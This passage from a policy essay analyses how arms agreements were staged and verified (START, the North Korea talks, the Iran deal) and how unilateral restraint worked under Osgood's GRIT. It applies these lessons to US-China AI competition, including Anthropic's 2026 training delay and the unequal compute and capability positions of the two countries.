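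Russia had other reasons to comply. It was short of money in the 1990s and could not have maintained the whole Soviet arsenal. The United States also paid for much of the dismantling, through a programme that senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had started in 1991. This was a side payment, a benefit outside the weapons that made the deal more attractive.

New START, the 2010 successor to START I, had no interim ceilings, so it offers a rough test of whether they mattered. It gave the United States and Russia seven years to get down to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and both met the February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). The comparison is weak because Russia was already below both of these limits when the treaty took effect, with 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers.

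Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding data and notifications and suspending inspections, as NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* records. These were limited, matching penalties of the kind Schelling recommended, and the central limits appear to have held despite them. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* includes one estimate that Russia did not significantly exceed those limits.

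New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep observing its limits informally for a year, but Washington never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Six days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. This conditional commitment is now hard to verify. Each side can count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but without inspections it cannot easily tell how many warheads are on each missile.

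In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that their joint statement set out no steps toward limits.

### North Korea: the big steps came last

In 1994 North Korea had one small working reactor, two larger ones under construction and an unfinished plant for extracting plutonium, a bomb material, from used fuel. This list comes from KEDO, the international consortium that later took charge of the American side of the Agreed Framework of October 1994. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains that North Korea promised to freeze these sites, later let inspectors account for all its nuclear material, and finally dismantle the sites. In return it would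 receive fuel oil and two modern reactors less suited to making bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, would check that North Korea complied.

| Step | Planned | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea freezes its sites | Within one month | Done on time |
| It receives 500,000 tons of oil a year | First shipment within three months | Began on time, later shipments often late |
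| Consortium builds two reactors | Finished by about 2003 | First concrete in August 2002 |
| IAEA accounts for past plutonium | Before key reactor parts arrive | Never happened |
| North Korea dismantles its sites | Complete when the new reactors are | Never happened |

The freeze held for eight years at the sites that inspectors watched, and North Korea never completed the two larger reactors. The United States fell behind schedule from the first year. The contract to supply new reactors was due by April 1995 but wasn't signed until December, and oil shipments ran late partly because Congress was reluctant to pay for them. President Clinton had promised North Korea's leader in a letter that he would use "the full powers of my office" to arrange financing for the new reactors (Clinton, 1994, *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*). But he did not control the budget, and opponents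 of the deal won both houses of Congress less than three weeks after the letter.

Such delays weaken a party's reason to comply. If North Korea valued a benefit 10% less for each year it had to wait, a five-year delay would have made the reactors worth 41% less to it, even if it never doubted that they would arrive.

North Korea was also cheating. In October 2002, American officials confronted it with evidence that it was secretly trying to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The consortium then stopped delivering oil. By the end of February 2003, North Korea had expelled the inspectors, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its small reactor. Throughout the freeze, it had kept about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

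Critics of the 1994 Agreed Framework blame its collapse on North Korean bad faith, while its defenders blame American delays. The timing doesn't show which side is right. Deliveries were falling behind schedule by 1995, and North Korea probably began acquiring enrichment equipment a few years later, either as insurance or because it had always meant to build a bomb. The order of the steps made its motive harder to determine. North Korea gave up little under the freeze and could reverse it within months, so a government with no intention of disarming could have accepted it. The inspections that would have tested its intentions were scheduled near the end.

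The next attempt used smaller steps. In September 2005 the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia agreed to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action". Under a 2007 plan, North Korea would shut its main nuclear complex within 60 days in return for 50,000 tons of oil. It would then disable the complex and declare all its nuclear programmes in return for another 950,000 tons.

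North Korea closed its nuclear complex three months late, because it first wanted back about $25 million that a bank in Macau had frozen under American pressure. It delivered the declaration of its nuclear programs in June 2008, six months late, and blew up the reactor's cooling tower the next day. The two sides then disagreed about the next step. The United States would not remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism until North Korea accepted a plan for verifying the declaration. North Korea replied that the agreement for that phase contained no such requirement, and it stopped disabling the complex.

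The United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in October 2008, but the talks failed that December over whether inspectors could take samples. By then North Korea had received about three-quarters of the promised oil or its equivalent. It left the talks in April 2009 and tested a second bomb in May.

Matching the steps limited what either side could lose at once, but it also let any dispute stop the whole process. If each of ten linked steps has a 90% chance of going through without a dispute, the chance that all ten do is about 35%. START I avoided this problem by giving both parties fixed deadlines, so neither could cite the other's lateness as a reason to wait.

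### Iran: relief only after a check

Iran's 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China tied its stages to named days.

| Day | Date | What was due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finalisation Day | 14 July 2015 | Negotiators conclude the text |
| Adoption Day | 18 October 2015 | Iran starts its cuts, while the US and EU prepare sanctions relief |
| Implementation Day | 16 January 2016 | IAEA confirms the cuts and relief takes effect |
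| Transition Day | 18 October 2023 | More sanctions end |
| Termination Day | 18 October 2025 | UN Security Council ends its special measures on Iran |

Only Implementation Day depended solely on verification. Before that day, Iran had to reduce its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It also shipped around 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. The other parties lifted sanctions the same day the IAEA confirmed the work. Iran took the risk of moving first, but it knew exactly what it had to do and who would judge whether it had done it. North Korea and the United States never settled those terms in 2008.

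The IAEA repeatedly found Iran within the deal's main limits, except that Iran twice slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors. The United States withdrew anyway in May 2018. President Trump objected that important limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The first objection concerns staging, because a party that knows when limits will expire may expect its rival to wait until then. But the main limits on enrichment still had years to run, and Trump had promised during his 2016 campaign to abandon or renegotiate the deal, so domestic politics explains the timing better than any failed step does. He could leave without asking the Senate because the deal was not a treaty.

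The two sides could also reverse their steps at different speeds. The United States restored its sanctions within six months. Iran had most of its unused centrifuges in storage, but American officials estimated that it would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. The United States could therefore leave the deal at little immediate risk to itself.

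Iran kept within the limits for another year. From May 2019 it abandoned them in stages, roughly every 60 days, and said it would reverse each breach if the Europeans delivered the promised economic benefits. Iran meant these small, reversible breaches to put pressure on the other parties without ending the deal. They failed to bring back enough trade, and in 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, not far from the roughly 90% used in weapons. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms at that level by June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

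### Why no country could veto the return of UN sanctions

Any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto a resolution. If Iran had violated the 2015 nuclear deal, restoring sanctions in the normal way would therefore have required Russia and China not to veto. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, avoided this by making sanctions return after a reported violation unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

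Under a mechanism diplomats call snapback, any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it failed to do so, the old sanctions returned automatically. A veto could block only that resolution, so it would bring the sanctions back.

It also mattered who had the power to start the process. The United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, but nearly every other Council member held that it no longer had the right. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so would expire on Termination Day. On 19 September only four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and nine were required, so the resolution failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese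 proposal for a six-month delay also failed, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

Snapback worked as designed, but it did little to change Iran's conduct. Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions, and a rule that prevents a veto cannot make a country enforce the result. Snapback was also a single large penalty, so once the Europeans had used it, they had no further relief to withdraw. Iran then said that a new inspection arrangement with the IAEA no longer applied. The conflict continued, and over a year later leaders meeting in Shenzhen discussed a war in Iran, among other subjects, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

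### Would the parties have complied anyway?

The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states are more likely to sign agreements they expect to find easy to keep. In their view, states obey most treaties with little enforcement because most treaties require little of them. Other scholars had concluded from the same record of compliance that enforcement matters little. Downs and his colleagues measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so these agreements need stronger punishments.

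Suppose 100 pairs of rivals consider an arms limit. Cheating would be pointless for 30 pairs and tempting for the other 70. If 27 pairs from the first group sign and comply, and 3 from the second sign and cheat, the compliance rate is 90%. A government in the second group would be badly mistaken to expect a 90% chance of compliance.

Abram and Antonia Chayes took a more hopeful view in *On Compliance* (1993), arguing that states usually break agreements because the wording is vague, they lack the means to comply or conditions change. They also argued that negotiating can itself change what a state thinks its interests are. On this view, better definitions and regular consultation often work better than threats. The 2008 dispute with North Korea partly fits their account, because the text for that phase left out verification, but the country's secret enrichment programme does not fit it.

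Later researchers tried to measure the selection effect for a treaty commitment not to restrict certain international payments. Von Stein (2005) found that much of the commitment's apparent effect came from which countries chose to accept it. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) responded by comparing countries that had been similar beforehand, and still found that the commitment changed behaviour. The dispute is therefore about the size of the selection effect, and four arms agreements are far too few to settle it.

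The four agreements differed in depth, however. New START was shallow for Russia, which was already below two of the main limits. START I required deeper cuts, but Russia would probably have lost many of its weapons anyway to age and lack of money. The INF Treaty made the Soviet Union destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including modern ones, though by then Gorbachev wanted to end the contest. The Iran deal was probably the deepest of the four for Iran, which gave up working equipment it had spent years building despite sanctions. Iran complied for more than two years when a clear reward followed a clear check, and for another year after the United States left.

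An AI limit that made Washington and Beijing give up something they are racing to obtain would require a major policy change from both, so the smooth completion of START I is weak evidence that they would keep it. The Iranian case is more relevant. It gives some reason to expect that a reluctant party will carry out a verified first step, but much less reason to expect that the other party will remain in the agreement for the later steps.

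## Can one side begin with a step of its own?

A government that cannot get an agreement, or cannot wait for one, can restrain itself first and invite its rival to follow. American and Soviet leaders tried this several times, and in 1991 it removed thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from frontline troops within about a year. It has worked best when both governments already wanted the result, and has achieved much less when the rival still hoped to gain by continuing. In AI, the clearest recent example is a delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026, but Anthropic is a company and did not address the delay to China.

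### Osgood's method

The psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known version of this idea in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT, and described it as "an arms race in reverse". In an arms race, each threat provokes another, and Osgood thought that each conciliatory step could prompt another in the same way.

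A state that follows GRIT publicly announces each step before taking it and explains that the step is part of a policy of reducing tension. It invites the rival to reply but demands no particular concession, so the rival can choose the reply it finds easiest. It then carries out the step on schedule even if the rival has not replied. Throughout, it keeps enough military force to defend itself. Its next steps are bolder if the rival reciprocates and smaller if the rival takes advantage.

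Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes Osgood's advice that unilateral steps should vary in place and in subject, from culture to disarmament, and that the opponent should not be able to predict the next one. He also wanted the steps to continue for a considerable time, even if the opponent ignored them or a crisis broke out elsewhere.

If two governments each promise to stop when the other does, both can keep their promises without ever stopping. GRIT is meant to end this kind of deadlock. One government takes the first step unconditionally, and only the size of its later steps depends on how the other responds.

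The danger is that a rival will accept the early steps and cheat on a later one. Osgood seems to have taken this more seriously over time. Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, notes that Osgood's 1980 list of criteria put much more emphasis on protecting the state that moves first. She also cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who behaved well on small matters will do so when the stakes and the temptation to cheat are higher.

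### How much a convincing step has to cost

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and later work, the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a gesture should reassure a suspicious rival if it requires a state to give up so much that an untrustworthy state would hesitate to make it. The payoffs in the first section show why reassuring a rival this way is harder than it sounds.

Suppose B cannot tell whether A is sincere, with the payoffs of the stag hunt, or insincere, with those of the prisoner's dilemma. B therefore races. A can give something up first and wait for B's reply. If this convinces B that A is sincere and B restrains itself, a sincere A will do the same and get 3 instead of 1, while an insincere A will race and get 4 instead of 1. Convincing B gains the sincere A 2 and the insincere A 3, so the insincere A would make any sacrifice that the sincere A would make.

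A step can therefore distinguish a sincere state from an insincere one only if it hurts the insincere state more. Scrapping weapons suited to a surprise attack has this effect, because a state that plans no attack has little use for them. Suppose a step of size *s* harms a sincere A by *s* and an insincere A by 3*s*. The sincere A will take any step up to 2, and the insincere A will take none above 1. A step between 1 and 2 will convince B that A is sincere, but a smaller one will not change B's view, since either kind of A would take it.

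B might also ignore a convincing step, and A bears the loss from the step either way. If A sees only a 60% chance that a convinced B will respond, its expected gain falls to 1.2 if it is sincere and 1.8 if it is not. The useful range for the step is then 0.6 to 1.2. A step of 1.5, which made sense when a reply was certain, is now too large to be worthwhile.

Real governments do not know these numbers, so B has to guess how much A gives up by taking a step. B may see a step as routine even though A considers it a sacrifice.

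### GRIT in the laboratory

Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, compared GRIT with two simpler strategies. They sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors and had each play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a simulated player. The simulated player cooperated half the time for the first ten rounds, then followed one of three strategies for the next ten: GRIT, tit-for-tat (copying the person's previous move) or constant cooperation. It cooperated in all of the last ten rounds.

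Only GRIT led people to respond cooperatively, and it worked on competitors as well as cooperators. Tit-for-tat probably failed because it meets a competitor's hostile moves with more hostility, and constant cooperation because it lets a competitor take advantage without consequence.

The wording of an offer matters too. In a related experiment, the simulated player sent some people a note after the tenth round. One version offered to cooperate if the other person did. Another said that the sender was going to cooperate, because that was how both would earn the most points. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one increased it more, especially in the final rounds, when the simulated player always cooperated and was easiest to exploit.

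These results support Osgood's idea of moving first, at least where a mistake loses a player a few points. They are weaker evidence about governments, whose leaders answer to allies and voters and may lose far more if the other side takes advantage.

### What happened when leaders tried it

| | Kennedy, 1963 | Gorbachev, 1985 | Bush, 1991 | Trump and Xi, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First step** | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere | No nuclear tests at all | Withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons | US suspends an export rule, China suspends rare-earth controls |
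| **Reply** | Halt to bomber production in five days, treaty in two months | None | Comparable cuts in eight days | Both moved together, by agreement |
| **Could the rival check?** | Yes, by detecting fallout | Mostly, with seismometers | Barely | Yes, importers would notice |
| **Result** | A lasting treaty, but the other gestures soon dried up | Soviet tests resumed after 19 months | Largely carried out, with doubts about Russia | Extended to January 2027 |

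On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline within ten days of Kennedy's announcement, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

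In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a real test of steps like Osgood's and concluded that they had worked almost too well. The Soviets began to offer initiatives of their own, which the Americans had to match to preserve the goodwill. By autumn the Americans had lost interest. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Etzioni attributed this to excessive public hopes, objections from allies such as West Germany and the approaching election year.

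There is good reason to doubt that Kennedy was testing anything. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said much later that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bidgood, who credits both Kennedy and the elder Bush with using GRIT, points out that Kennedy's papers list copies of Osgood's book, but this shows at most that the book reached the White House. More importantly, Kennedy announced in the same speech that the three governments had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow, so they might have reached a treaty anyway.

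Kennedy's step also gave up little. The United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests in 1962, could go on testing underground, and could resume atmospheric tests if the Soviets did. By the arithmetic above, such a step should have convinced nobody. It probably worked because Khrushchev needed little convincing after the Cuban missile crisis.

Gorbachev gave up more with his step and achieved less. He stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. He extended the halt several times while the Americans carried out more than 20 tests. The Reagan administration said that it needed tests to maintain and modernise its weapons, that it could not reliably verify a ban, and that the Soviets had hurried through their own tests beforehand. In July 1986 Gorbachev let a group of private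 American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, which partly answered the objection about verification. The United States still refused to join, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

Better evidence of Soviet sincerity would probably not have changed that answer, because Washington wanted to keep testing even if Moscow stopped. In Kydd's account of the end of the Cold War, the persuasive Soviet moves were larger ones, including the INF Treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that he would cut 500,000 troops. Those steps would have been very hard for a Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Europe.

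The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 were larger and faster than anything Osgood had in mind. Besides the withdrawals from foreign bases and ships, Bush promised to destroy all American nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range land-based missiles, and to take bombers off alert. Gorbachev's reply included similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. START I had taken nine years to negotiate, but by July 1992 the United States had brought home the weapons Bush had promised to withdraw.

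Neither side could inspect the other's cuts. That mattered little to Washington at first, because the weapons had lost most of their purpose with the collapse of the Soviet bloc in Eastern Europe, and the United States was better off without them whatever Moscow did. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, both governments also feared losing control of Soviet warheads. But when an American official, Stephen Rademaker, said in 2004 that Russia had not fully kept its promises, Washington had no inspection reports to prove it and no treaty to invoke.

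The most recent case is a negotiated exchange, so it is not GRIT, but each side's step is easy to reverse, as Osgood would have wanted. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced broad new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and each side suspended its new measure for a year from 10 November.

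Each government was giving up restrictions it had imposed only weeks before. This is an easy way to produce a concession, but encouraging it is risky because it rewards both sides for inventing new restrictions to trade away. The expiry date does give each side a reason to keep to the terms, though. The Indian newspaper Mint reported Bessent as saying that the two governments extended the truce by two months in September 2026. It will lapse in January unless they extend it again.

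Washington has added controls elsewhere despite the truce. On 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, a rule took effect that restricts overseas data centres from renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Two of China's leading AI developers, Zhipu and Moonshot, may have to delay their next flagship models as a result, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

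### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's reply

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which gives a model its basic abilities. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

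Both measures are partial. Smaller-scale research continues, though Amodei said it would make up for only part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people and a series of capability thresholds that a company could pass only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. They did not announce a matching delay, but they said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", and complained that they had to make such decisions without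 knowing what standards other companies were following.

OpenAI came closest to a reciprocal step when it published its record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Competitors can use those figures, so OpenAI gave something up by publishing them.

Anthropic's six-week delay will probably have little effect on the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The postponement is much shorter than six weeks because research continues during the delay.

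| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait, kept up from now on | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants Congress to require | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from a model with very wide uncertainty. They assume the waits apply throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. The second row also assumes the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Even so, the comparison suggests the wait, which drew less attention, could matter more than the delay.

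### Whether a company's step can reach Beijing

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much time Anthropic lost through the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. If the real loss was only two or three days, it was less than 2% of the lead, which even a company with no interest in restraint could easily accept.

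Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, and Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, as Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors thought the delay would cost Anthropic nothing.

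The same post objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can confirm that the company changed it. Commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had reached a natural gap between training runs. One replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. The prospectus is somewhat better evidence, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. For that reason, Tech Trenches accepted that Anthropic had probably moved something in its schedule.

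Beijing would also need to believe that the company's step reflected American policy, and it has strong evidence to the contrary. *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Trump called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. China can therefore infer little from a company's restraint about what Washington would do, and Washington could cancel its effect by encouraging other companies to speed up.

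Still, Chinese commentators treat Anthropic as more than an ordinary company. In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) observed that the official reaction treated Amodei's September essay, a personal blog post, as if it were White House policy. She quoted a Chinese researcher, Liu Shaoshan, who said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as decisive for national security.

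If Beijing does take the company's acts as a sign of American intentions, it will take the rest of Amodei's message the same way. He wrote in September that his proposals could slow China enough to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted that line with indignation. GRIT requires a step to be part of a policy of reducing tension and to come with an invitation. The November delay met neither requirement, and one of its main purposes, protecting model weights from theft, is partly a defence against China.

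China's press covered the delay. *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月* (樊, 2026), a short item for the business outlet Yicai, reported both measures in the context of the Democrats' return to control of Congress. A Chinese reader would reasonably see them as a move in American politics.

Amodei hopes mainly for domestic effects from such gestures. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy a responsible practice because job applicants and customers ask for it. This may work on OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic for the same engineers, but it has much less influence on the Chinese government. Anthropic could still help diplomats by showing that a 14-day wait is workable, since governments are more likely to negotiate over a measure that somebody has tried.

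### Whether the United States should pause first

A pause by the American government would be a much clearer signal than anything a company can do. Lifland argues that the United States should stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate. If China were still determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without falling behind. This is close to Osgood's method, but with a larger first step.

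He argues that China has to join sooner or later. He expects that making the risks very small will require many years of slower development. The American lead is far shorter than that, so the United States would be overtaken if it slowed down alone for that long.

Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful companies can build it safely. In his September essay, he argued that if democracies slow down on their own by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. She suggests that in practice the answer is always a larger lead. If so, no lead will ever seem large enough for the US to take a first step.

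Pausing may also shrink the American lead less than Amodei's limit implies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones, for instance by training on the output of American models. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down too. Limits on American companies' computing power or research would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

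That reassures Washington, but it weakens the signal. If China believes that the United States loses little by pausing, it will learn little from a pause. It could even suspect a trick, in which the Americans halt in public, continue in secret and leave Chinese companies with nothing to follow. Kydd's argument requires a step that a government bent on winning would lose more by taking than a government afraid of accidents would. A pause meets that requirement only if the other side can see that the work has really stopped.

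A pause would also not change the terms of a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib concludes that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" as leverage, and to trade the throttling for a deal in which both sides slow down. Such threats fit badly with GRIT, because they make a friendly first step look like the start of an ultimatum. But if Salib is right about China's objection, proof of American sincerity would not remove it.

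The historical cases support a time-limited first step. Kennedy and Gorbachev could both resume testing, and neither left his country defenceless while he waited for an answer. An American government could similarly halt large AI experiments for 60 days, let outsiders verify the halt, and invite China to respond as it chose, perhaps by stopping some of its own experiments or by offering access to its laboratories. The United States would give up more than Anthropic did with its delay, but if China ignored the halt, it would lose at most two months of its lead.

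## Which differences between the United States and China make equal steps unequal?

The United States has more capable AI models than China and far more computing power, so the same promise would burden the two countries unequally. The INF Treaty dealt with a similar inequality by requiring both sides to eliminate all the missiles it covered, which meant the Soviet Union had to destroy more. AI has no such simple end point, because both governments want to keep using it. Negotiators would have to define "equal", and most definitions would favour one side.

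| Difference | Step that is equal on paper | Whom it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American models are more capable | Both stop where they are now | United States |
| | Both stop at the same capability | China |
| The United States has more compute | Same ceiling on computing operations | China |
| | Same ceiling on electricity for AI | United States |
| China depends on American-designed chips | Both use only chips designed at home | United States |
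| China publishes more of its best models | Both stop publishing them | United States |
| American companies disclose more about safety | Each reports on itself | China |
| Americans expect more from superintelligence | Both promise not to build it | China |

In an agreement on AI capabilities, the United States would be the leading party, meaning the one ahead in whatever the agreement limits, and China would be the trailing party.

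### The gap in capability

ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese models were six to seven months behind American ones. The estimate rests mainly on work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models' scores on many tests and found an average lag of about seven months. ChinaTalk suggests the true lag may be about two months longer, because Epoch AI dates each model by its public release, and Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

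China would be further behind if it could not follow American companies. Its developers train on the output of American models (distillation), buy training data once it has become cheaper, and adopt methods that others have already tested. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages the gap would be 13 to 14 months.

That figure draws on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, and past progress suggests that this advantage should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimated that distillation removes about half of that lead, based on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with it. The 13-month figure is less certain than the observed gap, because nobody has seen Chinese AI develop without American AI to learn from.

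If the two countries agree to stop once their models reach a certain capability, the United States gets there first and stops, while China may continue for another seven months or so, until it catches up. If both instead freeze their current models, China stays behind for as long as the freeze lasts.

The United States might lose little of its lead over China by delaying the release of finished models, even though it has better models to hold back. If American companies waited another six months before each release, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer to learn from each new model, and ChinaTalk expects that the gap would change little.

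### Compute and the chips that supply it

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which analysts use as a unit of compute, and will reach 141,000 in early 2028. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

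China has plenty of electricity for data centres but is short of chips. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of power as the chips in Chinese data centres, so a Chinese data centre would have 40% of the compute of an American one with the same electricity supply. A limit measured in megawatts would therefore preserve an American advantage, while a limit measured in computing operations would constrain the United States long before China had enough chips to reach it.

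Huawei is unlikely to close the gap soon. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper that argues for tighter chip controls, cites a forecast that Huawei's chips will supply 4% as much compute as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China makes, its output in 2028 would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

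China makes up part of the difference with foreign chips. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress expects China's total compute to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of it on American-designed chips. Chinese companies would rent 2.8 million of the 8.8 million from data centres abroad, up from 1 million in 2026. These counts are rough, and ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* had earlier put China's total at 2.5 to 2.8 million.

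Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that Chinese developers will probably still prefer to train on Western chips for some years, because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and badly documented. If both countries agreed to do without foreign chips, the United States would give up almost nothing. China's dependence on Western chips also makes punishment unequal, because the United States can stop a Chinese company from renting American chips, while China supplies no computing power that American developers need.

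### Open models and what companies disclose

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an analyst who says these open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers. A promise to stop publishing powerful models would deprive Chinese developers of a way to win foreign customers, while the leading American developers already keep their best models closed. American businesses that use Chinese models, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, would also lose out.

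This difference may be shrinking, since MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed for security reasons. If China does this anyway, it will give up little by promising it to the United States, and the promise will be weak evidence of its intentions.

Open models also make Chinese AI easier to examine than American AI. American researchers can download a Chinese model and test it, but Chinese researchers cannot examine a model that OpenAI or Anthropic has not released. If both governments agreed to describe their best models, the United States would probably reveal more new information than China would.

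American companies publish more about safety than Chinese companies do. By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these developers and has an interest in stricter limits on them, but outsiders can check the count. Applying the same rule on publishing test results to both countries would therefore require a larger change from China.

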